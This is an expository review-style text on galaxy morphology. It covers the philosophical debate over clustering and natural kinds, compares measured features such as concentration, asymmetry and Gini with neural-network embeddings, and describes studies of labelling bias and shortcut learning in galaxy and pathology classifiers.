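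The philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) describes the debate that followed. Watson's claim is about how people discover kinds. He rejects the stronger idea that natural kinds are whatever an ideal clustering algorithm would find, because some kinds might be impossible to compute. He also takes the pragmatic view that different groupings can correctly answer different questions. For example, dividing galaxies into two groups might separate disks from ellipticals, while a finer division might also separate disks with large bulges from those with small ones.

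Tom Sterkenburg objected that most of the grouping is decided before the algorithm starts, because someone has to choose how to measure the distance between two objects, and that choice can determine the result. For example, suppose there are four galaxies, one for each combination of red or blue and barred or unbarred, with each property scored as 0 or 1. If differences in colour count double, the best division into two groups is by colour, with a total of 1 in the formula above, compared with 4 for a division by bars. If differences in bars count double, the totals are reversed and the best division is by bars. The algorithm can't determine which rule is the natural one.

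Sterkenburg's other objection is that clustering has no agreed measure of success. Its results can't be checked against correct labels, as predictions in supervised learning can. He cites Jon Kleinberg's 2002 theorem that no clustering method can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once. First, changing the unit of distance shouldn't change the groups. Second, every possible grouping should result from some set of distances. Third, the groups should stay the same if their members move closer together and the groups move further apart. There is therefore no ideal method whose results could count as natural by default.

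Watson (2023) answered both points in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg’s Commentary*. According to Mollema, Watson agreed that many clustering algorithms produce far-fetched categories, and defended only the claim that some of them can identify some natural kinds. He argued that the choice of a distance should count as part of the algorithm, because supervised learning also needs someone to decide what error to minimise, and excluding such choices would leave little of the idea of a learning algorithm. As measures of success, he pointed to stability and generalisation, which researchers can test by repeating the analysis on different samples of the data. In his restated claim, clustering, or something like it, is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds".

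The reply rebuts the charge that clustering does nothing, but it concedes much of Sterkenburg's argument. An essential component may still be a small one, and the choice of distance is no easier to justify when it is counted as part of the algorithm. Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the image flaws that dominated the masked autoencoder's features occur throughout the Euclid data. Galaxies whose images contain stray reflections could therefore be grouped together in sample after sample, and the group would tell astronomers nothing about kinds of galaxy.

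Mollema argues against Sterkenburg that which groups are natural kinds is an empirical question, so imperfect algorithms can still help scientists find them, even though no perfect one exists. This is a fair response to the use of Kleinberg's theorem, which rules out a method with all three properties but doesn't stop a method that lacks one of them from finding a real division. Against Watson, Mollema argues that "something very much like them" is too vague, and that everyday thinking doesn't usually arrive at natural kinds anyway. For example, people used the word "water" for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O. He would drop the word "natural" and limit Watson's claim to "kinds", meaning patterns that people find in their experience.

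Researchers often cluster galaxies by their embeddings, which complicates this debate because the network's training shapes the distances between galaxies. In Zoobot's embedding, two galaxies tend to be far apart if they differ in ways that help to predict volunteers' answers. Clustering those embeddings uses no labels directly, but the distances already reflect the human categories. The masked autoencoder avoids this, but its distances partly reflect flaws in the images. Even without a network, someone has to choose the inputs, and the five used for the GAMA map contained too little information about bars and spiral arms to separate them.

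Neither the algorithm nor the distance measure can show that a group is a natural kind, so the evidence has to come from what the group predicts. Ward relies on "cluster theories" of kinds, on which the members of a kind share many properties that tend to occur together, often because some mechanism keeps them together. For galaxies, this suggests grouping them by shape alone and then checking whether the groups also differ in a property not used to group them. Hubble's sequence does fairly well on this test, because Hubble sorted spirals by their appearance and those nearer the elliptical end also have less gas on average. But an average trend like this could come from a gradual scale as easily as from separate kinds, and k-means set to find two groups would return two in either case.

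## Direct comparisons of measured and learned features on the same galaxies

Researchers can compute measured features and an embedding from the same galaxy image and check how much the two have in common. From 2010 to 2019, they mostly tested how well each kind of feature let a computer reproduce human classifications. Later studies did not use these labels and instead looked for correlations between the features a network learned and those astronomers designed.

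### Six measured features

A galaxy fades gradually into the sky, so astronomers have to choose where it ends. Many use the Petrosian radius, the distance from the centre at which the brightness falls to a fifth of the average brightness inside that distance. Making the whole galaxy fainter doesn't change this ratio, so it doesn't move the boundary.

Concentration compares two circles around the centre. Lotz and colleagues define it as

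$$C = 5\log_{10}\left(\frac{r_{80}}{r_{20}}\right),$$

where $r_{20}$ and $r_{80}$ are the radii of the circles that contain 20% and 80% of the galaxy's light. If $r_{20}$ is 2 arcseconds (a small unit of angle on the sky) and $r_{80}$ is 10, the ratio is 5 and $C = 5 \times 0.70 = 3.5$. If the outer circle has to reach 16 arcseconds, the ratio is 8 and $C = 4.5$. Conselice (2003), in *The Relationship Between Stellar Light Distributions of Galaxies and their Formation Histories*, gives a range of roughly 2 to 5, with disks mostly between 3 and 4 and ellipticals above 4. By that standard, the first galaxy is probably a disk and the second an elliptical.

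Asymmetry compares the image $I$ with a copy, $I_{180}$, turned by 180 degrees:

$$A = \frac{\sum \lvert I - I_{180}\rvert}{\sum \lvert I\rvert} - B_{180}.$$

The sums run over the galaxy's pixels, and $B_{180}$ corrects for the asymmetry that noise produces even in empty sky. Suppose an image has only nine pixels:

$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&6&4\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I_{180} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\4&6&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

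The right-hand pixel in the middle row is brighter than the left-hand one, perhaps because of a patch of young stars. The two images differ by 2 in each of these pixels, and the total brightness is 20, so the fraction is 4/20 = 0.20. If the sky correction is 0.05, then $A = 0.15$. *Dependence of Galaxy Structure on Rest-frame Wavelength and Galaxy Type* gives the scale as 0 for perfect symmetry up to a maximum of 2. Raising the left-hand pixel to 4 would turn the middle row into a straight bar, and the fraction would fall to zero.

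Smoothness, also called clumpiness, uses the same formula but replaces the turned copy with a blurred one. Blurring removes small structures, so the difference between the two images measures how much light comes from star clusters and similar clumps. Despite the name, a higher value means a clumpier galaxy. Lotz and colleagues leave out the centre because a bright core also changes when blurred.

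To compute the Gini coefficient, astronomers sort the $n$ pixels from faintest to brightest and give the brighter ones larger weights:

$$G = \frac{\sum_k (2k-n-1)\,b_k}{(n-1)\sum_k b_k},$$

where $b_k$ is the absolute brightness of the $k$-th pixel in that order. For the nine pixels of the unturned image above, the number above the line is 64 and the number below it is 160, so $G = 0.40$. Rearranging the pixels would leave this value unchanged, because the formula ignores position.

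M20 does depend on position. Each pixel's brightness $f_i$, multiplied by the square of its distance $d_i$ from the centre, gives its moment. M20 compares the moments of the brightest pixels, which together hold a fifth of the light, with the moments of all pixels:

$$M_{20} = \log_{10}\frac{\sum_{\text{brightest 20\%}} f_i d_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} f_i d_i^2}.$$

The result is negative, and it is closer to zero when the brightest regions lie far from the centre, as in a merger with two bright nuclei.

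The Sérsic index comes from fitting a curve to the way brightness falls with distance $r$ from the centre:

$$I(r) = I_e \exp\left\{-b_n\left[(r/r_e)^{1/n} - 1\right]\right\}.$$

Here $r_e$ is the radius that contains half the light, $I_e$ is the brightness at that radius, and $b_n$ is a constant that depends on $n$. The index $n$ sets the shape of the curve. Setting $n = 1$ gives the gentle decline typical of disks, and $n = 4$ gives the bright core and faint outskirts typical of ellipticals. The fit assumes that the galaxy is smooth and symmetric, but Lotz and colleagues point out that this is wrong for irregular and merging galaxies.

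### How astronomers check the formulas

Because there are no reference values for a galaxy's true concentration or asymmetry, astronomers check whether a feature keeps its value across different images of the same galaxy, and whether it separates galaxies that differ in some other known way.

The simplest check is to measure the same galaxy twice, as Lotz and colleagues did for nine galaxies that appeared both in the Sloan survey and in an older set of images from other telescopes. In red light, the two measurements differed on average by 0.11 in concentration, 0.04 in asymmetry, 0.09 in smoothness, 0.02 in the Gini coefficient and 0.12 in M20. The difference in concentration is small, since typical disks and ellipticals differ by about 1.

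Both sets showed bright, nearby galaxies, so the team also deliberately degraded images of eight galaxies. Concentration, Gini and M20 changed by no more than about 10% as long as the average pixel's signal was at least twice the noise. Lower resolution caused larger errors in concentration and M20. Once a pixel covered more than 500 parsecs (about 1,600 light years), the cores blurred and both measurements were off by more than 15%, while the Gini coefficient was affected much less.

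Sazonova, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *statmorph-lsst*, ran a much larger version of this test. They took Hubble images of just under 190 nearby galaxies and produced about 64,000 copies with up to 18 levels of resolution and 25 levels of noise. They decided against simulated galaxies, which can start out free of noise, because large simulations lack fine detail and artificial galaxies built from smooth curves have no star clusters or dust. Instead, they used a fairly sharp, deep copy of each real galaxy's image as the baseline and measured how far the other copies departed from it.

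Where fewer than five pixels spanned a galaxy's Petrosian radius, concentration typically fell by 1.1, enough to give an elliptical the concentration of a disk. Asymmetry typically fell by 0.2 where the average signal was less than twice the noise. The Sérsic index had little systematic error across the whole sample, but its uncertainty was 20–40% because different combinations of parameter values fit the same galaxy almost equally well. Sazonova and colleagues also showed that blurring and noise alone could explain a change in concentration over cosmic time that other astronomers had reported from James Webb Space Telescope images. If they do, this is a clear case of mistargeting, because the formula gave a correct number for each image but the trend came from blurring and noise rather than from the galaxies.

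Astronomers disagree most about the Gini coefficient. Conselice (2014), in *The Evolution of Galaxy Structure over Cosmic Time*, suggests that Gini and M20 may resist noise better than asymmetry because measuring them doesn't involve subtracting one image from another. *Parametrising arbitrary galaxy morphologies* (2010) cites evidence that Gini depends strongly on noise and calls the coefficient "highly unstable". In the tests by Sazonova and colleagues, Gini typically fell by 0.08 at low resolution and by 0.05 in noisy images. Shifts of this size can matter, since Lotz and colleagues treated one dusty galaxy as a notable exception because its Gini value was 0.1 below that of similar types. The larger study seems more reliable here, since eight galaxies are too few to establish that a feature is stable.

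The choice of pixels can affect a measurement more than noise does. A mask marks the pixels that belong to the galaxy. If it is one pixel too wide on every side of the nine-pixel image, it adds 16 pixels of empty sky and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.80. Masks also change with image quality. Sazonova and colleagues found that their software separated some merging pairs in shallow images but joined them in deeper ones, where a faint bridge of stars became visible. Two catalogues of galaxies from the Sloan survey give different asymmetries because their makers used different code.

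Stability alone doesn't show that a feature is informative, because a formula that always gave the same number would be perfectly stable. Lotz and colleagues therefore measured 73 galaxies that are extremely bright in infrared light, many of them mergers. Most had higher Gini values than normal galaxies with similar M20 values. Neither formula uses infrared brightness, so this is better evidence that the two features measure something about the galaxies.

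### Reproducing the volunteers' answers

Early programs trained on Galaxy Zoo received numbers describing each object instead of images. In *Galaxy Zoo: Reproducing Galaxy Morphologies via Machine Learning* (2010), Banerji, Lahav and colleagues gave a small neural network up to 12 numbers for each of about 800,000 objects. They trained it on 50,000 of these objects to predict the volunteers' votes for three classes, and tested how the choice of numbers affected the result.

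| Numbers supplied | Early types matched | Spirals matched | Point sources and artifacts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, for colour and the fit of standard brightness profiles | 87% | 86% | 95% |
| 5, for concentration, shape and texture | 84% | 87% | about 30% |
| all 12 | 92% | 92% | 96% |

With the five shape numbers, the network classified 85% of the point sources as early types, because a star and a smooth elliptical are both round, concentrated and free of texture. The set of seven solved this problem by including a measure of how well the object matched a single point of light. The network could use only what people had chosen to measure, so these percentages depend as much on the choice of measurements as on the network.

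Colour helped the network but may also have misled it. With the seven numbers, the network confidently called 45 of the volunteers' early types spirals. Banerji and colleagues had spectra for 21 of these, and 10 were blue, a colour more typical of spirals. When they removed colour from the inputs, the network misclassified 116 early types for which they had spectra, and 46 of those were also blue. They suggest that some blue ellipticals may have more structure than red ones, though they consider the samples too small to be sure.

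Dieleman and colleagues trained their network on pixels instead of a list of measured features. The contest they entered gave its 326 entrants 61,578 labelled images and scored their predictions for 79,975 others. The network's typical error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging 17 networks reduced it to 0.075. When the volunteers strongly agreed, the network chose their most popular answer more than 99% of the time on most questions. It did worse on the size of the bulge and the tightness of the arms, where people also disagreed, and it never predicted some rare answers, such as four spiral arms. The results don't include a program that used measured features on the same images, so we can't tell from the contest how much the learned features added.

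*A Catalog of Visual-like Morphologies in the 5 CANDELS Fields Using Deep-Learning* (Huertas-Company, Gravet and colleagues, 2015) adapted the same design to distant galaxies. The labels came from 65 people, three to five of whom looked at each of about 8,000 galaxies. The paper reports that the network misclassified fewer than 1%, whereas programs based on concentration, asymmetry and smoothness had 20–30% contamination at such distances. The contamination figure comes from earlier work, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the large gap fits the finding that blurring gives distant ellipticals and disks similar values on those three measures.

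In *Machine and Deep Learning Applied to Galaxy Morphology*, Barchi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2019) computed five features for each galaxy: concentration, asymmetry, smoothness, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and a measure of how regularly the brightness changes across the image. They trained three standard programs (a decision tree, a support vector machine and a small neural network) to classify galaxies from these five numbers, and a convolutional network to classify them from the images. They repeated the comparison for samples with different minimum galaxy sizes, because small galaxies are more blurred.

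The table gives the percentage of test galaxies that each approach classified the same way as the volunteers did. For the measured features, it gives the result from the best of the three programs.

| Classes | Measured features, all sizes studied | Network, all sizes studied | Measured features, largest galaxies | Network, largest galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (elliptical, spiral) | 94.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
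| 3 (elliptical, unbarred, barred) | 71.9 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 82.7 |
| 7 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| 9 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| 11 | 49.4 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 65.2 |

The scores for two classes look better than they are, because about 87% of the largest galaxies were spirals, so always answering "spiral" would have scored 87% on them. The comparison also left out galaxies that the first Galaxy Zoo had classed as undefined, which are presumably the hardest to classify. Across the full range of sizes, the network's error rate was still only a quarter of the rate with measured features (1.3% against 5.2%).

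Adding bars made the task much harder for both methods. None of the five numbers measures a bar directly, which may explain why the programs that used them dropped to 72%. The network had the whole image but still reached only 81%. On average, 51% of the galaxies it classified as barred were barred according to the volunteers, partly because such galaxies were rare in the training data. Making the classes more equal in size raised this to 76%.

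The network's advantage was generally smaller for large galaxies. With 11 classes it fell from almost 14 points to 7.5, and with nine classes it was only one point. Some of the advantage may therefore come from handling blurred images better, though there were also fewer large galaxies to train the network on.

The two approaches made different mistakes. In a test that sorted 6,763 large galaxies into two classes, the decision tree disagreed with the volunteers on 72 galaxies and the network on about half as many, with no galaxy in both groups. The tree often failed when the software had not removed a bright neighbour from the image, while some of the network's errors were on galaxies near the edge of the image. If the volunteers had clearly mislabelled many of these galaxies, both approaches should have disagreed with the same labels. The lack of overlap suggests that clear labelling errors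 were rare in this easy sample, and that combining the two approaches could catch most of the remaining classification mistakes.

### Why the volunteers can't settle the comparison

All these scores measure agreement with people. If people don't notice a real difference between galaxies, a feature that captures it raises a program's score only when it also helps predict the labels. A feature that copies a human mistake does raise the score. The tests can therefore show which features are better for imitating human classification, but not which describe galaxies better.

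Dieleman and colleagues found a unit just before their network's output layer that responded to black lines across the image, which came from dead pixels in the telescope's camera. Volunteers tended to label such images "disturbed", a word meant to describe the galaxy, most likely because the picture on that button seemed to contain a similar line. Learning to associate the lines with this label improved the network's score. Huertas-Company and colleagues say that they aimed to replace human classifiers rather than to find a galaxy's correct type, and that any bias in the human labels would carry over to the machine.

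People designed the formulas for the measured features in Barchi and colleagues' study, but what the features measure also depends partly on the volunteers' labels. The team adjusted settings such as the mask threshold and the two radii in the concentration formula until the features best separated 1,000 ellipticals from 1,000 spirals, as labeled in Galaxy Zoo. They also replaced the subtraction in the asymmetry formula with a rank correlation between the original and the turned image. Before these changes, the best of the classic features was concentration, with a separation score of 0.79. Afterwards, all five features scored between 0.83 and 0.92.

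The comparison was also uneven because the network received every pixel, including those the team used to compute the five features, while the other programs received only the five numbers. The network's higher scores show that the image contains information about the classes that the five numbers leave out. A formula might still capture that information, and the study by Banerji and colleagues is a reason not to judge all measured features by one short list.

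Barchi and colleagues made one comparison that didn't depend on the volunteers. They used the decision tree to classify galaxies that the first Galaxy Zoo had left undefined, then looked up properties that de Carvalho and others had derived from the galaxies' spectra. Among 31,378 large galaxies, those classified as elliptical were typically older, about eight times as massive and richer in heavy elements than those classified as spiral, as astronomers would expect. The separation in mass and heavy elements was weaker when the sample included smaller galaxies. The team reports this check only for the tree. Running it for the network too would have compared the two methods more fairly than any of the accuracy scores did.

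Individual measured features can also diverge from a network's classifications. *Galaxy Morphological Classification Catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey Year 3 data* (2021) compares the ellipticals and spirals that a convolutional network identified, using all six measured features described above. Only the Gini coefficient differed consistently between the two classes on its own, but Gini and M20 together separated them cleanly.

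### Compressing galaxies without labels

Networks trained without labels don't learn to reproduce the volunteers' answers, though they are still trained toward other targets. *Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision* (Howie, Cheng and Baugh, 2025) used pictures of 3,548 galaxies from EAGLE, a computer simulation of how galaxies form. The simulation records how every star moves, so the team knew what share of each galaxy's stars belonged to a rotating disk. Most of the galaxies had large disks, so the team added rotated copies of the others to balance the types, which brought the total to 8,684 images. They also rescaled each colour band separately to remove differences in colour.

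Their network was a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder compresses the 196,608 numbers in an image to 35 features, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each feature, the encoder gives an average and a spread, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. Training reduces

$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt image. The second penalises features whose values stray from a standard bell curve, and $\beta$, here 0.0001, sets how much this matters. The team chose 35 features because adding more hardly improved the rebuilt images.

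They then compared the features with measurements of the same galaxies, using distance correlation. This ranges from 0, when two quantities are independent, to 1, and unlike ordinary correlation it can detect relationships that don't follow a straight line. No feature corresponded neatly to a single measurement. On average, 14.5 of the 35 features had a distance correlation of at least 0.3 with the galaxy's size, and six had a distance correlation that high with the Sérsic index.

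Some of this overlap came from the choice of axes. Howie and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations, called components, and ranks them by how much they vary between images. Ten to 12 components accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the 35 features. About two were now strongly related to size and about two to the Sérsic index. Over 25 training runs from different random starts, the first component was usually most closely related to size. In one run, the third component followed the Sérsic index closely (0.69), and changing it turned a galaxy with a bright bulge into a diffuse disk. In most runs, though, the information about disks and bulges was spread over several components.

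Howie and colleagues conclude that the network prioritizes size. This is plausible, because drawing a galaxy at the wrong size gets many pixels wrong at once. But most of the components held roughly a tenth of the variance each, so their order depends on small differences. The bell-curve penalty may also have made the features more equal. And the encoder had already discarded some detail from the pictures, so 99.9% of the variance in the features does not amount to 99.9% of the detail in the pictures.

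The network also has to record things that don't matter for classification, such as which way a galaxy points on the sky. It can't redraw the galaxy without that angle, so information about it was spread across the components. Howie and colleagues caution that the two kinds of feature are not directly comparable, because a measured feature isolates one property, whereas each learned feature contributes part of the whole picture. A weak correlation between them is therefore not a sign that either is wrong.

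To see how the components related to physical properties, Howie and colleagues arranged the galaxies on a flat map that kept similar ones close together. Galaxies with large bulges fell into two regions. Those in one were small, symmetric and no longer forming many stars, while those in the other were larger, lopsided and still forming stars. They take this as evidence that machine vision "delivers more detailed information than conventional structural measurements". Their maps make this less certain, because size, asymmetry and smoothness divided the galaxies in much the same way as star formation did. They don't report a direct test, which would use the measured features and the components separately to predict star formation in galaxies set aside for testing. Any link between shape and star formation in these images also depends on the rules of the simulation.

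*Automatic morphological classification of galaxies* (2021) describes an autoencoder for near-infrared images of real galaxies. Several clustering methods grouped the galaxies by their learned features, and the researchers assigned the groups to five classes: spheroids, early-type disks, late-type disks, irregular galaxies and unclassifiable objects. These classes corresponded closely to Gini and M20 values, although the clustering methods used the autoencoder's features instead. *The Classification of Galaxy Morphology in H-band of COSMOS-DASH Field* (2023) reports the same pattern in another set of images, with Gini rising and M20 falling from irregular galaxies to spheroids.

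This agreement shows that the clusters follow how light is distributed, and that a network can find roughly the familiar types without labels. It doesn't show that the types are natural kinds. The philosophical debate over clustering suggests that this would take evidence from properties that weren't used in the grouping. Gini and M20 come from the same sort of images as the clusters, so blurring could affect both in the same way. Howie and colleagues describe a more informative result from earlier work by Cheng and others, in which a network grouped galaxies by their structure in single-colour images. The groups turned out to differ in colour, which the network had no access to.

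### Measured and learned features in current surveys

Surveys are now too large for people to label more than a fraction of the galaxies. The Rubin Observatory in Chile will catalogue tens of billions of objects, and the Euclid telescope will image more than a billion galaxies (Zhao and Ting, 2026, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*). Many groups therefore train a large network once, often without labels, and reuse its embeddings for different tasks. Astronomers can reuse embeddings from Zoobot and the masked autoencoder for Euclid, for example.

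Zhao and Ting judge an embedding by how few labelled examples a simple program needs to predict something new from it, especially after a change of telescope or type of galaxy. They find that many astronomical models copy the design of successful language models, but clear demonstrations of this kind of transfer are still rare. Some researchers instead build networks that use only a few features at a time, such as Sparse Feature Networks, to make the features easier to inspect.

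Astronomers still use the formulas, too. Sazonova and colleagues ran their tests to prepare for Rubin, and published software with equations that estimate what a feature's value would be in a sharper or deeper image. They warn that these corrections are purely empirical, add considerable uncertainty for poor images, and need recalibrating for telescopes that blur images differently. They also proposed new measures of asymmetry and small-scale structure that should be less sensitive to image quality.

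Their 64,000 images are public, and they suggest training networks on them. Astronomers could also use the images to test existing networks. Every galaxy appears hundreds of times with different blur and noise, so they could measure how far its embedding moves when only the image quality changes, and compare that with the shifts in concentration or Gini.

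## Experiments on bias in human labels and in learned features

Human labels and learned features can both be wrong in a consistent direction while accuracy scores stay high. To detect this, researchers have compared the labels that similar galaxies receive in sharp and blurred images. They have also trained networks on data in which something irrelevant, such as the part of the sky or the hospital an image comes from, is correlated with the label.

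### How blur turns spirals into ellipticals

The telescope and the atmosphere spread every point of light into a small smudge, called the point spread function. When the smudge is nearly as large as the galaxy, it hides the spiral arms and the galaxy looks smooth. *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies* (Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider, 2018) shows a spiral galaxy that more than 95% of volunteers called elliptical, although its arms are obvious in a sharper image taken from space. Nobody could make out arms in the picture the volunteers saw, so the mistake wasn't due to carelessness. Willett and colleagues expect labels from experts and computer programs to have the same problem.

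The Galaxy Zoo team's first bias correction, described in *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010), assumes that among galaxies of the same true size and luminosity, the share of spirals is the same at every distance in the survey. If 60% of the near galaxies look like spirals but only 40% of the far ones do, the correction treats the difference as bias and adjusts the votes for the far galaxies. About 6% of galaxies were in groups where this changed more than half of the classifications. The method corrects the totals, so it can't show which smooth-looking galaxies have hidden arms. It can also overcorrect, as in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, where the share of galaxies with visible features fell with distance before the correction and rose with distance after it.

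The assumption fails for very distant galaxies, which we see as they were long ago, when the mix of types was different. For its Hubble Space Telescope images, the *Galaxy Zoo* team therefore simulated how nearby galaxies would look from much farther away and had volunteers classify the simulated images too. This measures the bias more directly, because the sharper original image shows what the galaxy looks like.

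### Experts, volunteers and a program compared

Cabrera-Vives and colleagues wanted a single number for the bias in any set of labels. They grouped galaxies by intrinsic properties (physical radius, luminosity and distance), and divided each group by how large the galaxies appear compared with the blur. Within a group, the share of spirals shouldn't depend on the blur. They took the share among the sharpest images, $f_{\text{sharp}}$, as the best estimate of the truth and computed

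$$L = \sqrt{\text{mean of } (f_{\text{observed}} - f_{\text{sharp}})^2},$$

where the mean runs over all groups, levels of blur and classes. For example, suppose that the share of spirals in one group falls from 0.6 in the sharpest images to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 as the blur increases. The squared differences are 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the shares of ellipticals give the same values, so $L = \sqrt{0.035} \approx 0.19$.

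They applied this to labels from two groups of experts, from Galaxy Zoo volunteers, and from a support vector machine program. Huertas-Company and others had trained the program on the smaller set of expert labels, using measured features such as colour, shape and concentration. The program's labels had the lowest bias, followed by those of the experts who had classified 14,034 galaxies, and then the volunteers' labels.

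Cabrera-Vives and colleagues also conclude that the program was less biased than the labels it was trained on, but the evidence for this is weaker. They could use only 1,843 galaxies from the training catalogue, and they acknowledge that the uncertainties in the comparison that included this catalogue made it hard to draw statistically significant conclusions.

A low $L$ also doesn't mean that the labels are accurate, since a program that labelled every galaxy a spiral would score zero. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues attribute their program's low bias to inputs that correlate with galaxy type at any resolution. That seems more plausible for colour than for concentration, which Sazonova and colleagues found drops sharply in blurred images. But Cabrera-Vives and colleagues also point out that a program that relies on colour will misclassify red spirals and blue ellipticals. Such a program avoids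 one bias partly by measuring something other than what the volunteers were asked to judge.

Selecting galaxies on which the volunteers agreed didn't reduce the bias. As the required level of agreement rose, the bias in the raw labels stayed about the same. It increased in the corrected labels because the Galaxy Zoo correction leaves nearly unanimous votes unchanged, on the assumption that they are right. A galaxy that almost everyone labels a spiral almost certainly is one, but almost everyone also labels a badly blurred spiral an elliptical. Researchers who keep only high-agreement labels to get a clean training set therefore keep many of these mistakes.

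### A network that copies the volunteers' bias

Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning*, trained ResNet50, a large image network, on the pictures that Galaxy Zoo 2 volunteers had seen. They used 121,984 galaxies, including 12,192 for testing, and labelled each "smooth" or "disk" by majority vote. They also trained the network on labels from an improved Galaxy Zoo correction published in 2016. The table gives the bias, $L$, with an uncertainty of about 0.01 for each value.

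| Labels | Bias |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' raw labels | 0.370 |
| Network trained on the raw labels | 0.378 |
| Corrected labels | 0.311 |
| Network trained on the corrected labels | 0.326 |
| Three measured features, with a model of the bias | 0.299 |
| Network trained on the raw labels, with a model of the bias | 0.287 |

The ordinary network matched 92% of the volunteers' raw labels and reproduced their bias almost exactly. For the last two rows, Medina-Rosales and colleagues built the expected mistakes into the training. They assumed that volunteers never mistake a smooth galaxy for a disk, and that they mistake a disk for a smooth galaxy with probability

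$$p = e^{-\alpha^2/(2\theta^2)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the galaxy's apparent radius divided by the size of the blur, and $\theta$, which they estimated from the data, is 11.25 for the network. A disk with $\alpha = 10$ would get the wrong label 67% of the time, and one with $\alpha = 30$ only 3% of the time. During training, the network therefore receives only a small penalty for answering "disk" when a badly blurred galaxy has the label "smooth", but a large one when the image is sharp.

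This lowered the bias, but partly because Medina-Rosales and colleagues chose $\theta$ on the assumption that the true share of disks doesn't vary with blur, and $L$ measures whether the share varies with blur. Better evidence comes from Hubble images of 11 test galaxies that the volunteers had called smooth and the new network called disks. Eight show signs of spiral arms, and the other three are unclear. The images weren't used in training, so they are an independent check, though a very small one. Medina-Rosales and colleagues didn't report the same check for galaxies that both the volunteers and the network called smooth, so we don't know how many hidden spirals the network still missed.

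The earlier program reduced the bias and ResNet50 copied it, but the two received different information. Blur is visible in the pixels, so ResNet50 could learn that blurred galaxies usually have the label "smooth", and this helped it match the volunteers' labels. The earlier program received a few measured features, some of which reveal little about blur. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues had warned that a program would reproduce the bias if its inputs allowed it to match the training labels perfectly. The sizes of the bias in the two studies aren't comparable, because $L$ depends on how researchers group the galaxies and because the training labels came from different people. A cleaner test would train both kinds of program on the same labels.

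### Training galaxies from another part of the sky

A network can also acquire a bias that isn't in the labels. Dhar and Shamir (2022), in *Systematic biases when using deep neural networks for annotating large catalogs*, tested whether the position of the training galaxies on the sky affects how a network classifies other galaxies. Position shouldn't matter, because elliptical and spiral galaxies each look the same on average in every direction.

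Their network was small, with five convolutional layers. They trained it on 3,000 ellipticals and 3,000 spirals from one region of the Pan-STARRS survey, and tested it on 8,000 other galaxies of each type from the same region. It misclassified 756 spirals and 150 ellipticals. They then replaced the training ellipticals with 3,000 from the opposite side of the sky and tested the network on the same 16,000 galaxies. Misclassified spirals fell to 408, and misclassified ellipticals rose to 251.

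Overall accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.9%, so someone looking only at accuracy would have preferred the second network. But that network also classified 449 more of the same galaxies as spirals. Dhar and Shamir suggest that it had learned to associate the sky background of the test region with spirals, because every image from that region in the second training set was a spiral. Astronomers who used such a network to classify the whole sky might conclude that spirals are more common in one direction than in another, which would be a startling result in cosmology.

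Dhar and Shamir repeated the second experiment 100 times with different random selections of galaxies. The averages were 406 misclassified spirals and 247 misclassified ellipticals, so the original result was typical. But they report no repeats of the first experiment, so its 756 misclassified spirals could partly reflect an unlucky run. They argue against chance by noting that no repeat of the second experiment had more than 291 misclassified ellipticals, but misclassifying ellipticals and misclassifying spirals are different kinds of error.

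A better test of the background explanation is to reverse which type of training galaxy comes from the test region. If the network uses the background as a cue, it should label more galaxies as spirals when the training spirals came from the test region than when the training ellipticals did. Dhar and Shamir ran both versions in two regions of Pan-STARRS and two of the Sloan survey, and half of the test galaxies in each region were spirals.

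| Test region | Test galaxies | Called spiral, with training spirals from the test region | Called spiral, with training ellipticals from the test region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS 1 | 16,000 | 7,843 | 7,857 |
| Pan-STARRS 2 | 16,000 | 8,144 | 7,747 |
| Sloan A | 6,000 | 3,265 | 2,572 |
| Sloan B | 6,000 | 3,009 | 3,024 |

The prediction clearly holds in two of the four regions. In the other two, including the one where misclassified spirals fell from 756 to 408, the reversal made almost no difference. The main comparison therefore shows that the choice of training galaxies affected the network, but it is poor evidence that the background was responsible. The best evidence for that comes from Sloan A, where the reversal changed the number of spirals by 693. Stars around the galaxies might have been the cue, since the survey recorded about twice as many stars in Sloan A as in Sloan B,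 but that doesn't explain why almost nothing changed in Sloan B.

Dhar and Shamir couldn't identify the cue, and mention atmospheric conditions and the camera's temperature as other possibilities. Training a network on patches of sky with the galaxies cut out would show whether the background alone can reveal the region. Larger networks might also behave differently. The labels came from earlier automatic classifications, and using only those with at least 90% certainty may not have removed regional errors. The experiment shows that a network can pick up such a bias, but not how common the bias is in existing catalogues, since few astronomers would deliberately take each type of galaxy from a different part of the sky.

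### Hospital signatures in medical images

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, so a microscope slide carries traces of where it was made. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined foundation models, which are large reusable networks like those that astronomers train for surveys. It reports that the models' embeddings predicted the hospital more accurately than the cancer type. When a classifier built on the embeddings got the cancer type wrong, images of other cancer types from the same hospital were often the cause. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) benchmarked 20 such models and found that none was robust enough to differences between hospitals.

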